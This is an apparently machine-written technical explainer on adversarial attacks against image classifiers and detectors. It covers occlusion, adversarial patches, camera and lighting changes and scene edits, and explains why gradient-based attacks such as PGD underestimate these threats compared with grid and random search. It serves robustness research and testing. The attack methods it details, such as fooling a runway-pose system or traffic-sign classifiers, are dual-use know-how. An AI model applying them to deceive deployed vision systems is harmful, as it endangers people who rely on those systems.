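# Adversarial attacks that cover parts of objects or change the scene, and why gradient-based tests can miss them

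## Pixel noise, occlusion and scene change as kinds of attack

An adversarial attack on an image model is a deliberate change to the model's input that produces a wrong output. Most research on these attacks concerns almost invisible noise spread over the pixels of a photograph. But an attacker can also stick something over part of a road sign, photograph an object from an unusual angle, dim the lights, put another object next to it, or use an image editor to turn the street behind it into a snowfield. People notice these changes and still name the object correctly.

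Adversarial examples are older than modern neural networks. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) traces them to theoretical work of 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found that they could construct adversarial examples for neural networks and simpler models by following a gradient, the direction in which a function rises fastest. Gradient methods have dominated research since, but attackers outside the laboratory do not always use them. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, in which researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 page images that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had simply cropped, masked or blurred the pictures.

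### Classifiers, losses and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a function that takes an image x and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. The class with the highest score is the model's answer, or label. The image is represented as a list of colour values between 0 and 1, three per pixel, so a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. A loss function L(x, y; w) measures how wrong a model with weights w is on an image x whose correct label is y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to y, so it is near zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. Training adjusts w until the average loss is small, while an attacker changes x to make the loss large without changing w.

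NIST's definition of an adversarial example requires some similarity to the original input, such as a small distance. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopts a broader definition from earlier work, which covers any input that an attacker has deliberately made so that the model gets it wrong. This definition suits occlusion and scene change better, since a half-covered sign may be numerically very far from the bare sign. Under either definition, an untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a label the attacker chose beforehand.

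Gilmer and colleagues also sort attackers by what they may change. The strictest rule requires that nobody be able to tell the altered input from the original. A looser rule permits any change that preserves the content. For example, a pirate restreaming a pay-per-view boxing match can crop or re-film the picture to get past an automated copyright filter, and viewers will still watch it. Even looser rules allow any input that does not look suspicious, or any input at all. Occlusion and scene change mostly belong under the content-preserving rule, which requires the correct answer to be the same for the changed image as for the original (label preservation). Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need undetectable changes and found no compelling case. This is a reason to doubt invisible noise as a model of real attacks, but not as a scientific tool. Its great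 advantage for research is that its rules can be written in one line of mathematics.

### The pixel-noise attack

The threat set is the set of all changed versions of an image that the rules allow an attacker to produce. For a pixel-noise attack it contains every image x + δ whose change δ has a size of at most ε:

‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

The sum runs over all colour values, and p determines how size is measured. With p = 2, the Lp norm is ordinary straight-line distance. As p goes to infinity, it becomes L∞, the largest change to any single value. L0 is the number of changed values, although it is not strictly a norm. The images within distance ε of x form a ball around x.

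The standard way to search this ball is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the centre of their method. For an L∞ bound each step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y; w)) )

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss would rise as each colour value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, up or down, and α is the length of the step. The projection Π then moves the result to the nearest point of the ball, which for L∞ means clipping each value to within ε of the original. The attacker starts at a random point in the ball, repeats the step until the loss stops rising, and may restart from another point. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of length ε from the original image.

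This climb is not guaranteed to find the worst image in the ball, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around single images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The peaks were far apart but nearly equal in height, and they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence concerns small L∞ balls and does not carry over to occluder positions or camera angles, where the loss can have flat stretches and jumps.

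Adversarial training turns the attack into a defence. At each step the trainer attacks the current model and then adjusts the weights to classify the attacked images correctly:

min over w of the average of [ max over δ in the ball of L(x + δ, y; w) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on its results. Robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack, measures how well this training worked. The best CIFAR-10 model that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 had a robust accuracy of 46% against their strongest attacks, and later training methods have raised that figure. Attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attack causes the intended error. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because researchers often attack only images that the model already classified correctly. If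 a model is correct on 80% of test images and an untargeted attack succeeds on half of those, the attack success rate is 50% and the robust accuracy is 40%. Both rates depend on the attack as well as the model, and a weak attack makes any model look more robust than it is.

PGD needs the gradient, and therefore the inside of the model. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, classify attackers by the information they have:

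- A gradient-based attacker knows the weights and can compute derivatives. Security researchers also use the term white-box for an attacker with full knowledge of the system.
- A score-based attacker submits images and reads the scores, from which it is possible to estimate a gradient numerically. Each run of the model on one candidate image is a query.
- A decision-based attacker learns only the final label, as with many commercial services.
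- A transfer attacker builds a substitute model, attacks that, and tries the resulting images on the real target.

An attack that uses less information about a model is not always weaker. Brendel and colleagues tested an attack that used only the model's output labels, and it found changes about as small as those found by the best gradient methods of the time. Some techniques that hide a model's gradients also do not hide its labels.

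### One formula for noise, occluders, cameras and editors

Replace the sum x + δ by a general function, and the same mathematics covers every attack mentioned so far. Let the image generator G take the original image or scene x together with attack parameters θ, the quantities that the attacker chooses, and return the image that the model receives. The attacker solves

max over θ in Θ of L( G(x, θ), y; w )

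where Θ is the range of permitted parameters. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020) uses this formula for natural changes such as snow and fog. The threat set is then every image that G can reach from x, written B(x) = { G(x, θ) : θ in Θ }.

For pixel noise, G(x, θ) = x + θ and Θ is an Lp ball. Here θ has as many entries as the image, 150,528 for the photograph above.

A moved occluder needs two numbers, a row and a column. Occlusion replaces pixels instead of adding to them, so

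G(x, θ) = (1 − m) · x + m · p

where p is the picture on the occluder, and the mask m, whose position depends on θ, is 1 on covered pixels and 0 elsewhere. A square of 32 by 32 pixels fits into the 224 by 224 image in 193 × 193 = 37,249 positions, and that is the whole threat set. If the attacker also optimises the printed pattern, θ grows by the 3,072 colour values of p and the occluder becomes an adversarial patch.

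When an attack changes the camera angle, x is a three-dimensional scene and G is a renderer, a program that computes the picture a camera would take. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, joined a renderer and a classifier into one chain. In their object-classification tests with the graphics program Blender, the attacker controlled 14 numbers: three each for the object's colour, position and rotation, and five for the lighting. When an attack instead rotates a finished picture in its own plane, G is the rotation and θ is a single angle between 0 and 2π.

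In an attack by editing instruction, θ is a sentence such as "make it a snowy evening", and G is a generative image editor that carries it out. Θ is then a set of sentences, with no small steps between them. Such editors commonly start from random noise, so the same sentence can yield different pictures. For G to be a function, the attacker must fix the random seed or include it in θ. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* describes an earlier version of this approach that uses numbers instead of words. No known equation turns a sunny street into a snowy one, so the researchers trained a generator on separate collections of pictures, one for each kind of weather, and used θ to control how the result varied, from a dusting of snow to a blizzard.

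A small Lp bound limits the attacker and also preserves the label, because noise that faint does not turn a cat into a dog. In the general formula, nothing in G guarantees that the label still applies. An occluder can hide the entire object, and an editor told to change only the background may redraw the animal in front of it. Whoever defines Θ has to exclude such cases or check for them afterwards. Otherwise, the attack will be credited with successes on images where the original label no longer applies.

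### What "non-local" means

Descriptions of these attacks often use the word "non-local", and they use it for different facts.

In the physical attacks that Zeng and colleagues tested, one parameter changes many pixels at once. Moving a lamp brightens one side of an object and darkens the other, so the attacker is limited by being unable to choose the pixels separately. On rendered objects, pixel noise changed the answer of AlexNet, an early neural network, in every case, whereas changing the light alone worked in 29.6% of cases and changing the surface material in 18.9%. The rate reached 94.4% only when the attacker could alter light, material and surface shape together, and the changes were then more visible than the pixel noise. The researchers capped the change to any colour value at 18 of its 255 levels, so these attacks stayed within a fairly tight L∞ ball even though they changed thousands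 of pixels together. They also tried and failed to reproduce successful pixel noise through physical changes to the scene. Either no such changes exist or their optimiser could not find them, and either way it is unsafe to treat physical attacks as a milder kind of pixel noise.

In other work, "local" refers to the small Lp ball around the original image. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* describes resistance to pixel noise as a local property because every permitted image lies close to the original. A non-local attack in this sense produces an image far outside any small Lp ball. Gilmer and colleagues point out that even shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel, which is barely noticeable, is a large change in every Lp norm for most images, because each sharp edge now sits on different pixels.

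The remaining use concerns objects that the attacker did not touch. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, pasted a cut-out elephant into a photograph of a living room and ran an object detector, a model that draws a box around each object and names it. As they moved the elephant around the image, the detector stopped reporting a cup and some books that the elephant did not overlap, and it labelled a chair as a couch. In a count over 29 images, with a fairly lenient test of what counts as a change, the pasted object disturbed the detection of the original objects at 20.6% of its positions, but at 4.5% of the positions where it covered none of them. The effect at a distance was therefore real but not the main one, and much of the disturbance came from covering the objects, at least in detectors of 2018.

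### How far an occluder is from the original image

The claim that occlusion leaves the ball is easy to check by arithmetic. Let an occluder cover 2% of a 224 by 224 image. The image has 50,176 pixels, so the occluder replaces about 1,003 of them, roughly a square of 32 by 32, and with them 3,009 colour values. Suppose that each value changes by 0.3, as when a grey card covers a somewhat lighter wall. Then

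‖δ‖₂ = √(3,009 × 0.3²) ≈ 16.5 and ‖δ‖∞ = 0.3

Common bounds for adversarial training on photographs of this size are 3.0 in L2 and 4/255, or about 0.016, in L∞. The small grey card's change is 5.5 times the L2 bound and 19 times the L∞ bound. To stay within the L2 bound, the card could change each colour value it covers by at most 0.055, which would make it nearly transparent. Even noise that changes every colour value in the image by the full 4/255 has an L2 norm of only 6.1.

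The size of the bound depends on the images. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) uses an L∞ bound of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 but 0.3 for MNIST, whose digits are almost pure black and white and stay legible under much heavier noise. The grey card would fall just within the MNIST bound.

Training with a larger ball does not solve the problem for photographs, because a ball large enough to contain the occluded image also contains images with no object left to classify. For example, if a photograph's colour values all lie between 0.2 and 0.8, a uniformly grey image lies within an L∞ distance of 0.3.

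## Why gradients fail or mislead

A gradient attack on a scene needs an unbroken chain of derivatives from the model's loss back to the quantities that the attacker controls. The loss depends on the image and the image depends on the attack parameters θ, so by the chain rule

dL/dθ = Σ (∂L/∂xᵢ) · (∂xᵢ/∂θ)

where the sum runs over all colour values xᵢ. The first factor is the slope that PGD follows when it looks for pixel noise. The second is the rate at which each colour value changes as the attacker moves θ. For pixel noise the second factor is trivial, because each parameter changes exactly one colour value. For an occluder, a camera or an image editor it depends on the image generator G, and most of the trouble starts there.

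Gradients can fail or mislead for four reasons, and fixing one often leaves the others in place. First, some choices have no intermediate values. Second, the image can change abruptly when an edge hides or uncovers a surface. Third, a correct gradient can lead to a poor local maximum or vanish on a flat region. Fourth, the pipeline may contain a part that the attacker cannot differentiate or access.

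### Discrete choices

A derivative describes the effect of an arbitrarily small change, but some attack parameters can't change by small amounts. An attacker who adds an object to a street scene can pick a bicycle or a dustbin, but nothing in between. If an occluder moves by whole pixels, it can sit in row 40 or row 41, and the loss is defined only at those whole-pixel positions, so it has no derivative with respect to position.

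One way round this is to try the neighbouring positions and move to whichever gives the highest loss. *Adversarial robustness in discontinuous spaces via alternating sampling & descent* (Venkatesh, Wong and Kolter) compares an earlier patch attack of this kind with a cruder method. The earlier attack adjusts the printed pattern by gradient and shifts the patch according to numerical differences in the loss. The cruder one places the patch at a few random positions and uses the gradient only for the pattern. With patches of 4 by 4 pixels on CIFAR-10 and a limit of 50 runs of the model per image, the classifier's accuracy was 38% under the shifting attack and 28% under random placement, so small steps between neighbouring positions used the runs less effectively.

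Another way is to make the choice continuous. Interpolation lets a picture move by a third of a pixel, and this works well because the result looks like a slightly shifted photograph. It works less well for choosing an object, because an equal blend of a bicycle and a dustbin is a translucent object that nobody could place in a real scene. At the end of the optimisation, the attacker must round to one object or the other, and the rounded image may no longer fool the model.

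### Edges that hide or uncover a surface

Even if the occluder can move continuously, the image may change abruptly, because a basic rendering program assigns each pixel to the single surface nearest to the camera. Venkatesh and colleagues give the example of a traffic sign turning out of its plane, where a tiny extra rotation uncovers some background and the pixels there change sharply.

A row of 20 pixels is enough to show what this does to a gradient. Number the pixels 0 to 19, so that pixel i extends from i to i + 1. An opaque card covers everything to the left of its edge, which is at position t. Let the classifier's loss depend on only two pixels. Pixel 14 shows the feature by which the classifier recognises the object, and covering it raises the loss by 5. Pixel 4 shows a distracting piece of background, and covering it lowers the loss by 0.1. If cᵢ is the share of pixel i that the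 card covers, then apart from a constant

L(t) = 5 · c₁₄(t) − 0.1 · c₄(t)

The attacker starts with the edge at t = 4.3 and may slide the card anywhere along the row. The best move is to slide it past pixel 14, which brings the loss to 4.9.

With hard coverage, each pixel takes the colour of whatever lies at its centre, so cᵢ is 0 until the edge passes i + 0.5 and 1 afterwards. As the card slides right, the loss stays at 0 until t = 4.5, drops to −0.1, stays there for ten pixels, and jumps to 4.9 at t = 14.5. The loss is therefore a step function, whose derivative is zero everywhere except at the two jumps, where it does not exist. Automatic differentiation returns zero without an error message, so PGD takes a step of length zero, and a careless evaluator records that the attack failed.

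With partial coverage, cᵢ rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the edge crosses pixel i. This is closer to a real camera, in which each sensor cell averages the light that falls on it. The loss now has a slope of −0.1 at t = 4.3.

Edge sampling makes the same repair for three-dimensional scenes. Rendering computes the colour of a pixel as an integral over the light that reaches it, and as Li, Aittala and colleagues, in *Differentiable Monte Carlo Ray Tracing through Edge Sampling*, pointed out in 2018, this integral contains visibility terms that have no derivative. Yet the integral as a whole changes smoothly when an object moves, just as the average colour of a pixel changes smoothly when a card slides across it. Their method therefore splits the derivative into two parts:

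- Inside each visible surface, ordinary automatic differentiation gives the change in colour.
- Along the edges, the program picks random points and multiplies the difference between the colours on the two sides by the speed at which the edge moves.

In the row of pixels, the first part is zero because the card and the background each have a constant colour. The whole slope of −0.1 comes from the second part, which automatic differentiation alone would have missed. The method handles camera position, the positions of an object's corners, materials and lighting. According to *edge sampling* (2022), a set of online notes on the method, it requires objects made of triangles that do not pass through each other, a scene without motion, and no point-sized lamps or perfect mirrors.

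### A correct gradient that leads nowhere

The slope of −0.1 is exact, but an attacker who follows it to increase the loss from t = 4.3 moves the card left, away from the feature. The attacker stops at t = 4, because covering or uncovering pixel 3 doesn't change the loss. If the attacker starts at t = 8, the slope is zero from the beginning, even though the best position is a few pixels away.

The classifier's gradient with respect to pixel 14, ∂L/∂x₁₄, is large, but the chain rule multiplies it by ∂x₁₄/∂t, which is zero as long as the edge is somewhere else. The same happens in two dimensions. When a plain square of 32 by 32 pixels slides sideways by less than a pixel, only the two columns at its left and right edges change, which is 64 of the image's 50,176 pixels. If the square has a printed pattern, the pixels underneath it also change, but pixels outside it still contribute nothing to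 the gradient.

Edge sampling does not help here, because the derivative was already right. *Plateau-reduced Differentiable Path Tracing* (Fischer and Ritschel, 2022) shows how often this problem occurs in practice. In one test, Fischer and Ritschel used Mitsuba 3, a modern differentiable renderer, to try to rotate a mug to match a reference picture. Once the handle had disappeared behind the mug, no small rotation changed the picture in a useful way, and the optimisation stopped. In another test, a sphere had to move forward from behind a second sphere. The optimisation moved it further back instead, because this shrank its shadow and reflection, which slightly reduced the error. When the task was to sort 75 coloured blocks, the optimisation moved misplaced blocks out of the picture. These tests involved matching a reference picture, not attacking a model, but an attacker who uses the same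 renderer to hide or reveal part of an object will run into the same flat stretches.

Soft rasterisers do more. A rasteriser is a fast type of renderer that projects triangles onto the image plane. Liu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Soft Rasterizer*, replaced the yes-or-no test of whether a triangle covers a pixel with a gradual one:

coverage = sigmoid( ± d² / σ )

Here d is the distance from the pixel to the triangle's nearest edge, the sign is plus inside the triangle and minus outside, and σ sets the width of the blur. The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and equals 0.5 at the edge. A similar smooth weighting replaces the choice of the nearest surface, so triangles behind others also contribute slightly. Liu and colleagues claim that gradients can therefore reach distant and hidden parts of an object, which is true up to a point.

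For the row of pixels, with the card's edge at t = 4.3 and distances in pixels measured from each pixel's centre, the formula gives different results for sharp and soft edges. With σ = 1 the edge is fairly sharp. Pixel 14 has a coverage of about 10⁻⁴⁵, which contributes nothing, and the slope is −0.01, still in the wrong direction. With σ = 25 the coverage of pixel 14 rises to 1.5% and the slope becomes +0.061, so the attacker now moves the card towards the feature. But the card's edge is now very blurred, with 27% coverage five pixels outside it and only 73% coverage five pixels inside it. No one can print such a card, so the attacker is increasing the loss on a picture that the model will never receive.

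The toy classifier also makes this look easier than it is, because its loss changes linearly with coverage. In a real network, the effect of darkening a feature by 1.5% can differ in size and even in direction from the effect of covering it completely.

Fischer and Ritschel also ran a soft rasteriser on their tasks, and it got past some of the flat stretches where Mitsuba had stopped. For the sphere hidden behind another, its squared error in the sphere's position was 0.007, against 52 for Mitsuba. On the mug the gain was much smaller, 0.027 against 0.075. The final positions were often somewhat off, which they attributed to comparing a blurred picture with a sharp reference. Most differentiable rasterisers also leave out shadows and reflections, so they have no gradient for an object that affects the picture only by its shadow. Fischer and Ritschel's remedy was to blur the scene parameters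 instead of the picture. This is a kind of smoothed gradient, which the next section covers with the search methods.

### Rotating and shifting a photograph

The clearest evidence that a working gradient can fail comes from an attack with no hidden surfaces and only three parameters. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated images by up to 30° and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width and height. The largest shift was 3 pixels for the small images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 24 pixels for the 299-by-299-pixel photographs of ImageNet. They interpolated between pixels, so the image changed continuously and the loss had a gradient with respect to the angle and both shifts.

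They then compared three ways to find the worst transformation of each image:

- The gradient attack started from random parameters and took 200 steps of PGD, each 1% of the permitted range.
- The worst-of-10 attack tried ten random transformations and kept the one with the highest loss.
- The grid attack tried every combination of 31 angles and 5 shifts in each direction, 775 in all.

The accuracies below are for networks with standard training. They include accuracy under a single random transformation, with no search for one that causes misclassification.

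| Change to the images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random transformation | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient attack, 200 steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random transformations | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid of 775 transformations | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On all three datasets, trying ten random transformations lowered accuracy more than taking 200 gradient steps. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the gradient attack did about as well as a single random transformation, which suggests that the gradient steps added almost nothing to the random starting point. The drop in accuracy it caused was between 27% and 33% of the drop caused by the grid search. An ImageNet model trained with random rotations and shifts had an accuracy of 66.0% on unmodified images, 66.1% under the gradient attack and 32.9% under the grid search.

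Plots of the loss against angle and shift explain the result. Engstrom and colleagues found many separate peaks, most of them low, and on MNIST large flat regions. The angles that fool a network also fall into separate intervals. For example, an image may be classified correctly at 5°, wrongly at 8° and correctly again at 12°. For pixel noise, by contrast, Mądry and colleagues found peaks of nearly equal height. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that the small number of parameters is part of the problem. This is plausible because an attacker who can move in only three directions has few ways off a low peak, whereas one who can move in 150,528, as with pixel noise, can nearly always find a direction that increases the loss.

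A weak attack can also rank models in the wrong order. Engstrom and colleagues compared standard networks with networks adversarially trained against pixel noise, and the gradient attack ranked them wrongly on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the adversarially trained network looked slightly more robust to rotation and shifting under the gradient attack (81.2% accuracy against 79.8%) but was far less robust under the grid search (1.2% against 26.0%). On CIFAR-10, it was far behind under the gradient attack (33.2% against 62.7%) but slightly ahead under the grid search (6.0% against 2.8%).

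The comparison somewhat favors worst-of-10, which tries ten points per image, while the gradient attack as described starts from only one random point. Gradient ascent from ten starting points would surely have done better than from one, though it would have needed much more computation.

*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) reports the same weakness in the gradient attack, using the same range of rotations and shifts. A CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 91.8% to 89.9% under the gradient attack and to 69.7% under the grid. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy fell from 68.9% to 65.6% under the gradient attack and to 37.9% under the grid. These networks had been adversarially trained with the same gradient attack, so some of its weakness against them is expected.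 On a similar CIFAR-10 network, raising the number of grid points from 775 to 7,500 lowered accuracy from 70.4% to 68.3%, so the grid also misses some errors, though far fewer than the gradient attack does.

### Pipelines that the attacker cannot differentiate or access

So far the attacker has had access to the whole calculation, from the attack parameters to the loss, but often part of it is inaccessible. A commercial service may return only a label. An image editor may be available only over the internet, so the attacker can send an instruction and receive a picture but cannot compute how the picture depends on the instruction. With a real sticker on a real road sign, sunlight and a lens help form the image, and there is no program to differentiate for that part of the process. Other components can be inspected but have no useful derivative, such as a step that rounds colours to whole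 numbers or one that picks the most confident of several detections.

For components of this last kind, attackers can use a well-known method that Athalye and colleagues described in 2018 for attacking defences that hide a model's gradients. The attacker runs the real component to compute the image and the loss, but uses the derivative of a smooth stand-in to compute the gradient. For rounding, the stand-in can be the unrounded number, whose derivative is 1. In the row of pixels, the attacker would draw the card with hard coverage, so that the classifier receives a sharp picture, and compute the gradient using partial coverage. This removes the false zero, but the gradient still has the slope of −0.1 and moves the card away from the feature, because supplying a missing derivative does not change the shape of the loss.

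An experiment in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, August 2026) shows several of these difficulties in one system. The software estimates an aircraft's position from a picture of the runway. A neural network of the YOLOv8 family finds the runway's four corners, and a geometric solver uses them to calculate the camera's position. The attacker rolls the camera, as when an aircraft banks, and in some tests also changes the contrast. The system fails if its estimate is more than 1,000 metres from the true position.

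The standard solver is an iterative program without usable derivatives, so Theau and Ducoffe replaced it with a differentiable one during the gradient attack. They used a strong variant of PGD that sets its own step size. It did no better than random search when the attacker could change only the roll angle, in ranges from ±2° to ±30°, and did worse when the attacker could also change the contrast. The median error under the gradient attack levelled off at around 500 metres with rolls of up to 10° and moderate changes in contrast. A gradient-free search that repeatedly divides up the range of parameters raised the median error above 1,000 metres within two seconds per image.

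Theau and Ducoffe blame the shape of the loss and rule out the differentiable solver that substitutes for the standard one. They compared the two solvers on 1,000 images. When both received the true runway corners, the median errors were nearly equal, at 69.6 metres for the standard solver and 69.9 for the differentiable one. With the corners that the network had predicted, the medians were 201 and 238 metres. But on those predicted corners the differentiable solver had a mean relative error of 58.6% against a median of 6.8%, so its errors were very large on some images. Theau and Ducoffe attribute this to severe outliers in the predicted corners, which are what a successful attack produces. The differentiable solver may therefore be least reliable where the attacker needs it most, and the comparison does not fully rule it out as a cause.

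Other parts of the system also make gradients unreliable. If the network reports several possible runways, the software keeps the most confident one, so the estimated position can jump when a different candidate becomes the most confident. If the network misses the runway, Theau and Ducoffe assign a fixed error of 5,000 metres, which is reasonable as a penalty but has a gradient of zero. The main experiments used 100 images and a single detector, so the size of the gap may not be the same for other systems. Engstrom and colleagues had found a gap in the same direction on much older classifiers.

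### Where gradients still help

Gradients are still useful for some attacks that cover objects or change the scene, most importantly the adversarial patch. Once the attacker has fixed the patch's position, every covered pixel depends directly on one spot of the printed pattern, so the attacker can optimise the pattern by PGD much as for pixel noise, but without the tight limit on the size of the change. Search without gradients is a poor substitute here, because even a small pattern has many colour values. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Venkatesh and colleagues, an evolutionary search for both position and pattern left the classifier with 52% accuracy, while an attack that tried a few random positions and used gradients to optimise the pattern left it with 28%, for about the same number of runs.

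Gradients can also help an attacker choose scene parameters, provided that the attacker starts from more than one point. Venkatesh and colleagues downloaded three-dimensional models of 56 traffic signs and let the attacker control the camera and the light through seven numbers. A grid search with about 16,300 runs of the attacked model per image reduced its accuracy to 35%. A coarser grid with a few gradient steps from each point reduced it to 27%, with about 15,300 runs. The grid supplied the starting points, and the gradient helped find stronger attacks near them.

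Gradient steps helped more when the attacker controlled more parameters. With 225 runs per image and seven parameters, adding them to random search lowered accuracy from 60% to 51%. With 17 parameters, which included the colour of the light and the material of the sign, they lowered it from 38% to 23%. The true advantage is somewhat smaller, because the budget counts a gradient step as one run even though computing the gradient takes extra work. The trend makes sense because random guesses cover three parameters reasonably well but 17 hardly at all, and a local slope is more useful when there are more directions to choose from.

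A gradient attack that is too weak for testing can still be good enough for training, where it has to supply useful examples but can miss some errors. Yang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks against either five gradient steps or the worst of ten random transformations, and tested both with the grid. When training also penalized differences between the network's outputs on the original and transformed images, the gradient version reached 77.8% and the random version 75.9%. Without the penalty, the gradient version reached 69.7% and the random version 71.2%.

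Whether an attack has a gradient therefore depends on how the attacker describes it and which parts of the pipeline the attacker can reproduce. A sticker's position has no gradient if the sticker moves by whole pixels, but it has one if the sticker is drawn with interpolation. The sticker's pattern then has a gradient too. When the sticker is on a real sign in front of a camera, neither gradient is available until someone builds a simulator of the street that is accurate enough to attack instead. A better renderer or a copy of the closed component may make a non-differentiable attack differentiable, but its loss will still have the same low peaks and flat stretches.

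## Searching without reliable gradients

Gradient-free search treats everything between the attack parameters θ and the loss as a black box. The attacker proposes a value of θ, generates the image, runs the model and reads the loss L(θ). This works with any image generator, including one that is discontinuous, makes discrete choices or runs on someone else's server. Its drawback is the number of queries it needs.

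In the earlier example of a row of 20 pixels, hard coverage gives a loss of 0 while the card's edge lies left of 4.5, −0.1 between 4.5 and 14.5, and 4.9 beyond that. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, but a few well-spread guesses are enough to find the best region. Searching becomes difficult when the attacker has many parameters instead of one.

### Grids and random samples

Grid search picks evenly spaced values for each parameter and tries every combination. On the row of pixels, the positions 2.5, 7.5, 12.5 and 17.5 are enough, because the last one covers the feature. A grid can miss a narrow region of errors between its points, and each added parameter multiplies the number of combinations. With four values each, 3 parameters need 4³ = 64 runs of the model, 7 parameters need 4⁷ = 16,384, and 17 parameters need 4¹⁷, about 17 billion. At 1,000 images per second, testing a single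 photograph takes 16 seconds with 7 parameters and 199 days with 17.

Worst-of-k sampling draws k random values of θ and keeps the most damaging one. If a share q of the permitted values misleads the model, the chance of finding at least one of them is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

On the row of pixels, q is 27.5%, so ten draws find an error 96% of the time. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula, but it often determines q. If an error occurs only when every parameter is in the upper half of its range, q is 1/8 with 3 parameters and 1/131,072 with 17. If only two of the 17 have to be in the upper half, q is 1/4, and random sampling finds the error easily, while a grid wastes nearly all its runs varying the other 15.

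Accuracy under this attack is hard to interpret without knowing k, the number of samples. In *Affine-Invariant Robust Training*, Barbany Mayor (2020) attacked MNIST digits by varying six parameters: two shifts, a rotation, a shear and two scale factors. A network trained against the worst of 10 samples was 75.9% accurate when tested with 10 samples and 39.6% accurate when tested with 100.

### Greedy replacement

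A greedy search keeps one candidate, changes one part of it at random, and accepts the change if the loss rises or stays the same. It doesn't need derivatives or a measure of distance between candidates, so it also works for choosing an object from a list or replacing a word in an editing instruction.

A search that accepts only improvements can miss attacks that need several changes together, because it evaluates changes one at a time. Suppose a classifier recognises a bicycle by either of its wheels. Covering one wheel hardly changes the loss, and only covering both causes an error, so the search may never place the first sticker. Accepting ties helps if the first sticker leaves the loss unchanged, but not if it makes the attack slightly worse.

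Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, used a greedy search to test whether an attack has many local optima. Their program brightened one randomly chosen colour value at a time until the classifier made a mistake, then shrank each change as far as it could. Different random seeds led to different final images of different quality. These were pixel-noise attacks. Mądry and colleagues had found peaks of similar height for such attacks by following gradients, so a problem that is easy with gradients can still give uneven results with a greedy search.

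### A gradient for a loss that jumps

A loss with jumps has no useful gradient, but its average over nearby parameter values does. Let z be a vector of independent standard normal random numbers and s the width of the neighbourhood, and define the smoothed loss as

Lₛ(θ) = E[ L(θ + s·z) ] = ∫ L(u) · φₛ(u − θ) du

where E is the average over z, and φₛ is the bell curve of width s. On the right, θ appears only inside φₛ, which is smooth. The derivative therefore falls on the bell curve and not on the loss, and the derivative of φₛ(u − θ) with respect to θ is φₛ(u − θ) · (u − θ)/s². Writing u as θ + s·z again gives

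∇Lₛ(θ) = (1/s) · E[ L(θ + s·z) · z ]

The average of z is zero, so subtracting the constant L(θ) from the loss changes nothing on average and reduces the noise. With n random directions, the estimate is

g = (1/(n·s)) · Σ [ L(θ + s·zᵢ) − L(θ) ] · zᵢ

In words, the attacker tries random nearby changes and moves towards those that raised the loss.

For the card with its edge at t = 4.3, the smoothed slope is −0.039 when s is 1 pixel and +0.042 when s is 5 pixels. It turns positive at about s = 3.6, when the neighbourhood is wide enough for the distant feature to outweigh the small dip nearby. A soft rasteriser also needed a wide blur to reach the feature, but it blurred the picture. With this smoothing, every picture the model receives shows a sharp card in a possible position. Fischer and Ritschel also blur the scene parameters to deal with flat stretches.

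But the estimate is noisy. With s = 5, only 2.1% of the random positions reach the feature. In about two-thirds of attempts with 20 queries, none of them does, and the estimate points left, away from the feature. According to *Generalized Bayesian deep reinforcement learning* (2024), the error tends to grow with the number of parameters, more samples reduce the random part of it, and a width that is too small lets noise in the system spoil the estimate. *Dimensional Peeking for Low-Variance Gradients in Zeroth-Order Discrete Optimization via Simulation* (2026) points out that even unlimited samples give the gradient of the blurred function, not the original. Averaging may erase a very narrow peak in the loss, even though a single point on it would be enough for a digital attack.

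Averaging exact gradients over the same random positions gives a different answer. In *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) prove that the estimate from loss values is correct on average even where the function jumps. They use a single step from 0 to 1 to show that the average of exact gradients can be wrong. Every sample lands on one of the flat sides, where the gradient is zero, so the average and the variance are both zero. An attacker who judges estimates by their variance will therefore trust the wrong one. Replacing the jump with a steep ramp makes the average correct in theory, but a similar problem remains in practice because few samples land on the ramp.

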